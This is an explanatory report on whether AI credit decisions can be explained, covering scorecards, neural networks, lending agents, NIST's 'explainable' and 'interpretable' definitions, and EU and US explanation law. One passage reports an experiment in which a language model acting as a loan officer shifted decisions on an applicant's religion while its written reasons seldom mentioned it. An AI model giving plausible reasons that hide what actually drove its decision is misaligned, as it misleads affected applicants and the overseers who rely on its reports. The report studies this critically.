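# Can explanations of AI keep pace with more complex systems? What risk frameworks mean by "explainable and interpretable"

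## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out how and why an AI system reaches its outputs. Lending laws, data protection rules and risk frameworks call for some form of it. Risk frameworks are published sets of practices, usually voluntary, that organisations use to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. Many researchers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them in its AI Risk Management Framework. It uses "explainable" for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretable" for why it did so and what the output means to its user.

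Some systems are far easier to explain than others. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper for financial regulators, describes deep learning and large language models as often difficult to explain, and banks now use both. Lenders, for example, use systems of very different complexity for the same job. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. Any of three systems could have produced the refusal.

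### One refusal, three systems

The simplest case is a scorecard, a table of about ten lines that each award points for one fact about the applicant. The bank adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. In an invented example from *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), the applicant scores 201 points against a cut-off of 210, so the bank refuses the application. The card gives 37 points for more than two earlier credit approvals at the same bank and 33 for at most one. This applicant got 33, and can work out that having more than two approvals would have added only four points, too few to change the decision. The card, the applicant's details and the sum are a full account of the decision.

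The points have a history of their own. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a 16-variable scorecard from 10,459 records of home-equity credit lines. They scaled it so that 500 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 against serious arrears and every further 20 points double the odds:

score = 500 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 50)

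A borrower with 480 points therefore has estimated odds of 25 to 1. For one variable, months since the last missed payment, the analysts merged two categories by hand because the raw data did not show the steady trend that the task required. An auditor would want to know about that choice, although the applicant's score is still a sum of points.

Even when a credit score is a sum, the "main reason" for a refusal depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. US rules describe comparisons both with applicants who only just passed and with all applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the main reason can change with the comparison group even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same.

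The bank could instead use a large neural network to estimate the risk of default from the applicant's transaction history. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a family of such networks called PRAGMA, with between 10 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers, which its developers trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and then adapted to credit scoring and other tasks. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that a network of this type at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, brought a 1.25% improvement in a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers, about three times the gain from a typical new model there. It also reports that the bank deployed such models to more than 100 million users. A full account of the refusal would include every arithmetical operation between the transactions and the risk estimate, and a description of what those operations amount to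 in terms a person can follow. The bank's computers hold the first part, but nobody can yet supply the second in full for a network of that size.

In the third case the bank hands the application to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The agent is built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It reads the form, requests bank statements, looks up the employer and writes a recommendation to refuse. Researchers already simulate such arrangements. In one set-up in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a language model acting as a loan underwriter can either decide at once or first ask for one more piece of information. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) gives separate agents the roles of credit analyst, risk officer and borrower advocate, followed by an underwriting review.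 In industry, EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt’s lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026) reports that Klivvr, an Egyptian financial technology company, expects soon to let agents make underwriting decisions without human approval.

A full account of the agent's refusal would have to include its instructions, the documents it fetched, those it could have fetched but didn't, the text it wrote along the way, and who had authority to accept or overrule the recommendation. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) adds access rights, stopping rules and the logging of actions to what a lender must settle for such tools. A good log can show that the agent requested a tax return but not a landlord's reference. Why it did so depends on what the language model computed at that step, so the difficulty of explaining a neural network recurs at every step.

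### Parameters, training and the limits of publication

Here, a model is a formula that turns inputs into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. On a scorecard, the parameters are the points (or the statistical coefficients behind them), and each one belongs to a named fact, such as owning a car.

A neural network has the same two ingredients, arranged differently. In its plainest form, each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of parameters *W*, adds a list of parameters *b* and applies a simple fixed function *f*, which gives *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The result becomes the input to the next layer. The parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A program runs past loans with known outcomes through the network, measures how far the estimates miss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and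 repeats this a very large number of times. Because no person picks the final values, nobody can give the reason for any particular one.

A bank could publish every parameter of its neural network and still not explain why it refused a loan. Anyone with enough computing power could then reproduce the refusal exactly. But reading a billion parameters, which would take about 32 years at one per second, would not reveal the reason for it. A single parameter in the middle of the network does not stand for income or missed payments, and whether it raises or lowers the applicant's risk estimate depends on many other parameters and on the rest of the application.

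Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles to explaining an AI decision, a distinction that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) takes from the computer scientist Ed Felten. If a lender keeps a simple scorecard confidential, publishing it solves the problem, but publishing a neural network does little if its own developers cannot follow how it works.

### Ways in which explanations differ

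Suppose the bank writes to the refused applicant, "Your debts are too high for your income." If the network's output depended on the debt ratio, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. If the output depended instead on a pattern of purchases common in one neighbourhood, the same sentence is merely plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader but is wrong. An applicant who believes it may spend a year paying off debts and then be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stress this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Using the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

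*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as loan officers on pairs of synthetic applications designed to differ in a single respect. In one pair, the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, approved one version and rejected the other. In its written reasons, which never cited religion, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in the rejection but was outweighed by good creditworthiness in the approval. One such pair proves little, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, its reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. The effect is small, but a loan officer would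 rarely have found it by reading the reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness by intervening instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a check from earlier work, which is to randomise the network's parameters and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on what those parameters were. Such tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

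Explanations also differ in where they come from. A scorecard is a directly readable model, one simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation. As Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) put it in the NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, "the model itself is the explanation". For the neural network, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Such a method might test many slightly altered versions of the application, record how the risk estimate changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) points out that many of these methods assume a table of clearly defined inputs. That makes them awkward to use on an agent that has read letters and statements. The agent's language model can write out reasons as it works. This text, called a reasoning trace,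 comes from the same system that makes the recommendation, but it does not make the system directly readable. The religion experiment shows how much the trace can leave out.

An explanation may cover one decision or the whole model; researchers usually call these local and global explanations. With a scorecard, "Your score was 201 and you needed 210" explains one decision, while the card itself explains the whole model, and the reader can calculate the score from the card by hand. With a neural network, a statement that is true of one applicant, or of the average applicant, may be false for the next. Bücker and colleagues say that global explanations serve to check for systematic discrimination, and local ones to account for an individual application.

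Finally, an account may concern the process or the outcome. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes this distinction in guidance written with the Alan Turing Institute. Process-based explanations, according to ICO's *explaining decisions made with ai summary*, give information about the governance of a system across its design and deployment, while outcome-based ones tell people what happened in a particular decision. For the refused loan, the process includes who chose the training data, whether anyone tested for discrimination and who can reverse a refusal. A bank can document all of this for a network that nobody can read, which helps to explain why process accounts appeal to institutions. They do not tell the applicant why this application failed. (The ICO has the guidance under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became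 law in June 2025.)

### Who asks, and what they need

Much of the disagreement about what counts as a good explanation arises because several people want one for the same loan decision. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) works through a lending case much like this one, and other authors cover the remaining roles.

- The applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and something to do about it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) names the two aims of people in this position as seeking recourse and contesting the decision.
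- The loan officer has to decide whether to go along with the system's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar past applicants and what happened to them.
- The developer wants to find faults, for example the kinds of application on which the model is least confident.
- The auditor checks how the bank built and tested the model, and needs documentation of the data, the assumptions and the code that is good enough to reproduce it.
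- The regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law, and may also need to reconstruct individual cases. In a fraud-detection example, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) lists tamper-evident logs among the requirements of regulators and compliance officers, while the fraud analysts in the same organisation need to see which features of a transaction raised the alarm.

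One document will rarely serve all five. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity end-users seek. Phillips and colleagues describe a related tension between accuracy and accessibility. A detailed account may describe the system correctly but be useless to the applicant, who may understand a shorter one that leaves out much of what the system did.

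### Five views and three questions

There are five main views on how organisations can meet the demand for explanation. The first is that consequential decisions should use models people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that organisations should avoid opaque models in high-stakes cases unless they can prove that no readable model is as accurate. The second is that a post-hoc explanation, computed after the decision, can give people what they need while the organisation keeps the more accurate model. The third comes from researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find out what computation a trained network performs and hope to replace approximations with knowledge of the mechanism. The fourth is that language models can state their own reasoning, with training and checks to make those statements faithful. The fifth is that people can govern a system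 they do not understand, as long as they test it, monitor it and keep good records.

Three open questions divide these views. The first is whether understanding of AI systems grows as the systems grow or falls further behind. The hopes for research on network internals depend heavily on the answer. The second is whether an explanation short enough for a person to use can be fully faithful to a system with billions of parameters. This matters most to those who would rely on post-hoc methods or stated reasoning. The third is whether even good explanations help the people who receive them catch or contest a wrong decision.

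## How NIST defines explainable and interpretable

NIST, a measurement institute, publishes its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use. It developed its definitions of "explainable" and "interpretable" through reports and drafts published between August 2020 and January 2023. In the earliest, NIST wanted every explanation to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The framework's section on explanation omits this condition but refers readers to a report that includes it.

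### The four principles, in draft and final form

The series began with *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), which NIST released for public comment. Phillips and colleagues published the final version in September 2021. *NIST Requests Feedback on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), preserves the draft's wording. Every principle changed between the draft and the final version.

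| Principle | August 2020 draft | September 2021 final |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for "all outputs" | The system gives or contains evidence or reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | "Individual users" can understand the explanation | "The intended consumer(s)" can understand it |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the system's process for generating the output | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or" accurately reflects the process |
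| Knowledge limits | The system operates only within its design conditions "or" when it is confident enough | The system operates only within its design conditions "and" when it is confident enough |

The explanation principle changed the most. Under the draft, a bank that uses a neural network to refuse a thousand loans must give evidence or reasons for each refusal. Under the final version, a process-based explanation is enough. Phillips and colleagues define "process" as the procedures, design and workflow behind a system, including its documentation and information about its data. On a literal reading, good documentation of how the bank developed the network would satisfy the principle.

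The same "and/or" loosens the accuracy principle, since a correct account of the process would now be enough. But in their discussion of risk, Phillips and colleagues still write that an explanation has to be both accurate and meaningful to be useful, and they warn that a wrong account of how an algorithm predicted someone's re-arrest could lead to a miscarriage of justice.

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* includes a separate accuracy principle because the explanation and meaningful principles don't require an explanation to be faithful. The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, and the meaningful principle requires only that the recipient understand what the system provides, so a merely plausible explanation would satisfy both. The accuracy of an explanation is also separate from the accuracy of the decision. A bank may be right to refuse a borrower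 who would have defaulted but give the wrong reason. It may also describe exactly how its system reached a mistaken refusal.

Phillips and colleagues say that how accurate an explanation needs to be depends on its audience. Their example is a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The alert would score poorly on some measures of accuracy because it omits why forecasters issued the warning, but its brevity helps people take shelter quickly. An engineer debugging a system needs the internal steps, however long the explanation. The report therefore allows "flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics". This flexibility is sensible for tornado warnings, but it leaves open how much a lender may omit before a short explanation becomes misleading.

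The final version is stricter about knowledge limits. It requires a system to be operating within its design conditions and to be sufficiently confident in its answer, whereas the draft joined these conditions with "or". The draft would therefore have allowed a home-loan model to assess a shipping company if the model was confident in its answer. Phillips and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a system that identifies birds. It should report that it can find no bird in a picture of an apple, and that a blurred picture of a bird is too poor to identify the species.

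In October 2020 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2020), which represents large technology companies, told NIST that it disagreed with what it took to be the draft's premise, that every AI system must be explainable. It argued that an application that turns profile pictures into Renaissance portraits probably needs no explanation, but one that decides on mortgages does. It also considered the draft's word "obligates" too strong. In the final version, Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems may not need explanations, and they address the principles to systems "intended or required to be explainable". Someone else, such as a legislator or the organisation itself, has to decide which systems those are.

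Microsoft (2020) wanted NIST to start from who needs to understand a system and why, and called universal metrics for evaluating explanations impractical. The final report likewise warns that metrics for explanations "may not be universal or absolute". Phillips and colleagues credit a public workshop and the comment period in general, so the similarity does not show that either company's letter changed the report.

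ITI also asked NIST to rule out any early use of the principles for testing or certifying products, because a certificate based on unproven measures could create misplaced confidence. NIST researcher Jonathon Phillips expressed a similar concern in the agency's news release on the draft, where he doubted that anyone yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability. In the final report a year later, NIST still described measures of explanation accuracy as under development, although standard measures of decision accuracy had existed for years. NIST therefore could not yet tell anyone how to check whether a system met the accuracy principle.

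One passage of the 2021 report is out of date. Phillips and colleagues describe a two-way interaction in which a person questions the system and the system asks for clarification or suggests other lines of inquiry, and they write that they knew of no system that did this. Language models now do it every day. Being able to converse doesn't make their answers faithful, so the accuracy principle has become more important since NIST wrote it.

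### Mechanism and meaning

The distinction between the two words comes from psychology. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), David Broniatowski, who also worked on the four principles, argued that explanation and interpretation are different mental processes. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, whereas an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver's interpretation is that the car should go to a mechanic.

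Broniatowski bases this on fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store what they perceive at several levels of precision at once, from the exact details to a rough "gist". When they decide, they prefer the least precise version that still separates the options in a way that matters to them.

The gist of a figure can be more informative than the figure itself. Broniatowski imagines several programs that classify online accounts as malicious or harmless, when both kinds are equally common. One is right 52.4% of the time, which an expert recognises as barely better than tossing a coin. Another is right only 26.7% of the time. A novice would rank it last, but the expert realises that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. Both people have the same figures, but the expert has the background knowledge to interpret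 them.

Broniatowski concludes from this that, while developers use a detailed account of the mechanism to find faults, people who know the subject but not the software would do better with a simple description in familiar terms.

His medical example shows the difference most clearly. A system uses a patient's symptoms to estimate a 5% to 10% probability of bacterial infection, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the symptoms, the weight the model gives each, and the sum that yields the probability. The interpretation for the doctor is that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, they could cause unpleasant side effects, and unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance.

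Of those three statements, only the one about the chance of helping depends on what the model calculated. Side effects and resistance justify the recommendation, but neither is among the model's inputs. An interpretation like this can be true, useful and suited to its reader while describing little of how the system reached its output. This doesn't matter to the doctor, because the medical facts hold whatever the model did. But if a bank justifies refusing a loan by saying that heavy debts make default more likely, which is true of borrowers in general, the applicant still doesn't know whether debts affected the decision.

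Both of Broniatowski's worked cases, the antibiotic and a rejected application to rent a home, use logistic regression, a statistical formula that gives each input one weight, much like a scorecard. In the rental case, an analyst can put the applicant's details into the equation and find that a missing rental history contributed most. Broniatowski acknowledges in a footnote that deep neural networks are harder to analyse. His distinction between explanation and interpretation still applies to them, but producing the explanation, which takes routine arithmetic in his examples, is an unsolved research problem.

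### From perception to a representation of mechanisms

When NIST started turning this work into a framework, it began to treat both properties as dependent on the user's perception. Its October 2021 discussion draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, divided sources of risk into technical attributes, such as accuracy; attributes that depend on how people perceive a system; and guiding principles, such as fairness. It placed explainability and interpretability in the second group, together with privacy, safety and the management of bias. Attributes belonged in this group if judging them required a person, whereas technical attributes could be measured automatically.

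The taxonomy defines explainability as the user's perception of how a model works, such as what output to expect from a given input. This definition makes sense given NIST's observation that a user who wrongly infers how a model operates is at risk when it does something else, and that full disclosure does not prevent the mistake if the user lacks the technical knowledge to follow it. But defining explainability as perception makes it harder to separate understanding from the feeling of understanding, because a persuasive but false account changes the user's perception just as a true one does.

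For each property, NIST gave an "underlying assumption" about why people perceive risk. For transparency, the assumed cause is a lack of information. For explainability, it is a lack of technical background, and for interpretability, it is an inability to make sense of the output or put it in context. One of these assumptions later reappeared in the framework.

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in March 2022, kept the three groups and placed explainability and interpretability under "Socio-Technical Characteristics". *NIST will cultivate trust in AI by developing a framework for AI risk management* (2022) describes this group as covering how people and societies use and perceive AI systems.

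Five months later NIST dropped the division. The second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 18 August, had a single list of seven characteristics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on second draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). "Explainable and interpretable" was one of them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the new definitions in *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). They are almost the same as those in version 1.0, which NIST released in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reproduces the relevant part of that version.

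| Document | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski, April 2021 | The ability to describe accurately the mechanism that led to an output | The ability to relate an output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values |
| Taxonomy, October 2021 | The user's perception of how the model works | The extent to which a user can tell whether the model serves its function, and what its output implies for other decisions |
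| Second draft, August 2022 | A representation of the mechanisms underlying "an algorithm's operation" | The meaning of the output in the context of the system's designed purpose |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 | A representation of the mechanisms underlying "AI systems' operation" | The meaning of the output in the context of the system's designed purposes |

The second draft improved on "perception" by bringing the mechanism back into the definition, but it did not restore Broniatowski's word "accurately". The late change from "an algorithm" to "AI systems" widens the task, though it looks minor. For a loan-reviewing agent, a representation of the algorithm would cover the language model, while a representation of the system would also have to cover its tools, its instructions and the documents it fetched.

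### What section 3.5 asks for

Version 1.0 covers explanation in section 3.5, which defines the terms and gives some advice in four paragraphs. Organisations may manage the risk from a lack of explainability by describing how a system works in terms that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. They can often address risks to interpretability by communicating why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation.

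None of this requires the description to be faithful. A "representation" of a mechanism can be good or bad, and NIST sets no standard for telling which. The framework defines accuracy in its section on valid and reliable systems, but only for the system's results, not for explanations of them. Faithfulness enters section 3.5 only through its references to the final report on the four principles and Broniatowski's paper, both of which call for accuracy.

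NIST probably meant explanations to be faithful to the system, though section 3.5 does not state this condition. A false account does not describe how a system works. NIST also expects explainable systems to be easier to debug and monitor, and a developer cannot debug with a false account for long. The omission still matters in practice, because an auditor who works through the section line by line will check that descriptions exist and suit their readers, but will find no instruction to test them against the system.

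The section ends by separating "how" from "why" and adds a third question, "what happened" in the system, which it assigns to transparency. For the agent that recommended refusing a loan, the log of its actions shows what happened. The computation inside the language model at each step would show how the agent reached its recommendation. The answer to "why" might be that the agent found no proof of steady income, so the applicant should supply some.

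"Why" is ambiguous here because it can refer to a cause or a justification. Broniatowski used it on both sides of his distinction. In one passage, interpretability helps users understand why an algorithm made a decision, while in another, the explanation of "why" a program rejected a job candidate lies in its technical implementation. NIST used the word only for interpretability. If the agent's "why" is a justification, anyone who knows lending can judge whether it is a good one. But a reader of a refusal letter will usually take it as a cause, and only evidence about the mechanism can support a causal claim.

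Section 3.5 also keeps the taxonomy's assumption that "perceptions of negative risk" stem from an inability to make sense of the system's output or put it in context. In 2021 this assumption applied only to interpretability, but version 1.0 applies it to both explainability and interpretability. Version 1.0 drops the assumption about technical background and the corresponding sentence on transparency.

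NIST's assumption is weak as a general account of why people want explanations. It treats worry about an AI system as a failure to understand it, which better communication would relieve. That is sometimes right, but in the experiment on religion and loan decisions, the model's written reasons made sense and a reader could easily put them in context. The problem was in the decisions, and a faithful explanation would have rightly increased the perceived risk. Explanations can also help people find faults in a system, and NIST's remarks about debugging and audit fit that purpose better than its stated assumption does.

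Earlier in the framework, NIST writes that organisations "might face a tradeoff between predictive accuracy and interpretability" in some cases, and between interpretability and privacy in others. It offers no formula for settling these trade-offs. It says the choice depends on the values at stake in each setting, and that organisations should make it in a transparent and justifiable way. NIST does count an "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable" system among the undesirable outcomes, so accuracy alone is not enough. Phillips and colleagues had already recorded a disagreement about whether accuracy and interpretability conflict, with Rudin arguing that interpretable models are often just as accurate.

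### Two vocabularies

Many researchers use NIST's two words almost the other way round. Broniatowski quotes Rudin's definitions. For Rudin, an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, has a form that its designers have constrained so that people can use it or so that it obeys known facts about the subject. An explainable model involves a second model, built afterwards to explain a black box.

| What the word describes | NIST's framework | Rudin |
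|---|---|---|
| A calculation that people can follow directly | Explainable | Interpretable |
| A separate model, built afterwards to account for an opaque one | No term of its own | Explainable |
| What an output means for the user's decision | Interpretable | No term of its own |

The reversal is incomplete, as the gaps in the table show, but it still causes confusion. The name "mechanistic interpretability" follows researchers' usage, although the field studies what NIST would call explainability. Other definitions do not distinguish the two terms. Broniatowski quotes one by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in which interpretability is the ability "to explain or to present" output in understandable terms.

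NIST has not been consistent either. Five months after Broniatowski's paper appeared, Phillips and colleagues used "self-interpretable" for models that a human can read directly, which is Rudin's usage. The framework's sentence about predictive accuracy also makes more sense with that meaning. Restricting a model to ten readable lines might well reduce its accuracy. But NIST's own definition of interpretability concerns what an output means in context, and telling a user that need not change the model, so it is hard to see why accuracy would fall.

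Suppose a bank contracts with a software supplier for an "interpretable" credit model. A supplier using Rudin's definition would deliver a scorecard. One using NIST's could deliver a neural network with a screen showing the loan officer what each score means for the decision. Both would have met the contract as they understood it, but only the scorecard would let the officer follow the calculation. Contracts and policies that use "explainable" or "interpretable" need to specify which meaning applies.

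### From definitions to tasks, and the revision

The framework turns its definitions into tasks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The matching task, MEASURE 2.9, is to explain, validate and document the model, and to interpret its output in context so that organisations can use and govern it responsibly. Like the definitions, the task separates mechanism from meaning and includes no test of whether the explanation is faithful.

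NIST's Playbook, a companion collection of suggested actions, goes further. It warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems, and recommends testing explanations for properties that include fidelity, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness. However, this recommendation is outside the definition, in a document even less binding than the voluntary framework.

In July 2024 NIST published AI 600-1, a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI systems such as language models. Under MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests that organisations apply explanation methods and document the results. The methods include changing a prompt to see how the answer changes, removing parts of the input, and building a simpler surrogate model. Most of these are post-hoc techniques, and running one does not establish that its result is faithful. NIST also suggests recording the model's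 architecture, data, training and limitations, which are part of a process-based explanation.

In July 2026, NIST's online copy of version 1.0 of the framework carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Section 3.5 mentions none of these, so the directive gives NIST no direct reason to change the definitions of explainability and interpretability. The section on fairness, which begins with "equality and equity", is more likely to change.

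## What laws and other standards require an explanation to contain

NIST's framework is voluntary for banks, but data protection and lending laws are binding. Two of these laws require the explanation to match what the system did, a condition missing from section 3.5 of NIST's framework. The rules differ in who must explain, who receives the explanation and how much it has to contain.

### The European right to an explanation

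The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data that organisations hold about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must provide this information.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions explaining an automated decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that people could claim at most general information about how a system works. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), finding "a genuine right to an explanation"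 in Article 15 itself.

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. A Vienna court later saw clear signs that this information was false.

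An expert appointed by that court said the agency should hand over CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. This is roughly a scorecard with her rows marked. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must therefore be faithful to how the result was reached. A general description of credit scoring would not meet this requirement, nor would reasons that could have justified the refusal but played no part in it. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the agency described to CK, the agency has to explain the difference.

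The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The CJEU ruled that a company cannot meet its duty merely by providing a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the process. Either might be perfectly faithful, but the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and few could do that with a page of equations. The duty still applies when the calculation is complex, so a bank that uses a neural network cannot refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is too complicated to summarise.

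The judges suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to say how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. A bank might write, for example, that the applicant would have passed with two fewer missed payments. It can check this by running the model again on the altered application, without knowing anything about the network's internal workings. The statement is then true of the change the bank tested, but gives no information about other changes. The CJEU left the national court to decide whether such a statement would be enough in CK's case.

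It is less clear how much detail the explanation needs beyond that. Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used that data. If only the first requirement applied, a company whose network processes an entire transaction history could answer "your transactions over the past two years", which would be true but would barely help someone contest a refusal. The press release is not binding, but the phrase "procedure and principles" in the judgment also supports requiring an explanation of how the data was used.

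The Vienna court also asked whether the information must be full enough for the recipient to verify it, since a company could give a false explanation to people who cannot check it. The CJEU's answer includes no right to verify the explanation. Another part of Article 15 lets people check that their personal data are correct, but not whether the company has truthfully described how it uses them. Regulators and courts are better placed to check, because a company that claims trade secrecy must show them the disputed information, and they decide how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

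The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* recounts the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that a credit score itself counts as the decision if the credit agency's client "draws strongly" on it. In that case, the agency can't avoid the rule by arguing that it only supplies a number and its client decides. The same reasoning could cover a lending agent whose recommendations a loan officer routinely approves, but probably not if the officer weighs each file independently.

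### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It imposes two duties of explanation for these systems, one to the organisation that uses the system and one to the person affected.

Article 13 requires a provider, the company that develops a system, to make it transparent enough for a deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. These cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

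The instructions therefore have to be correct, but Article 13 sets no test for whether each explanation a system generates is true. A provider could correctly state that its product displays three reasons with every score, even if those reasons poorly reflect how the score was calculated. The article uses "interpret" much as NIST does, to refer to what the output means to a bank that has to act on it.

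In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a stronger Article 13, which would have required deployers to understand in general how the system worked, well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. The final text dropped this link between understanding the system and explaining its decisions. A bank may therefore have to give an applicant an explanation that its supplier is not clearly obliged to make possible, so the bank needs to cover this in its contract with the supplier.

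Article 86 sets out the bank's duty. If a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it will mainly be used in cases the GDPR rule does not cover, such as that of the independent loan officer.

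The phrase "main elements of the decision" is ambiguous. If a loan officer refuses an application after reading an AI agent's recommendation, the main elements could be the officer's own reasons, which the officer can state. A stricter reading also includes whatever led the agent to its recommendation. Article 86 does not use the CJEU's words "actually applied", but an invented reason could hardly count as meaningful. The CJEU has not yet settled how much of the AI system's reasoning the bank must disclose.

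Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, then postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

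These dates clearly apply to Article 13. It is less clear whether they apply to Article 86, which is outside the chapter whose dates the European Commission had proposed to change. But the Article 86 right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is inside that chapter. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would have to overcome the objection that this rule does not yet apply, whereas the GDPR right is available now.

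### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given credit applicants a narrower one since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

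The regulation requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision. The lender cannot say merely that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

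The duty is otherwise light. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "too many recent credit enquiries" without saying how many would have been acceptable. A US notice can therefore be much shorter than the explanation CK could demand, but it must be true and include every main reason.

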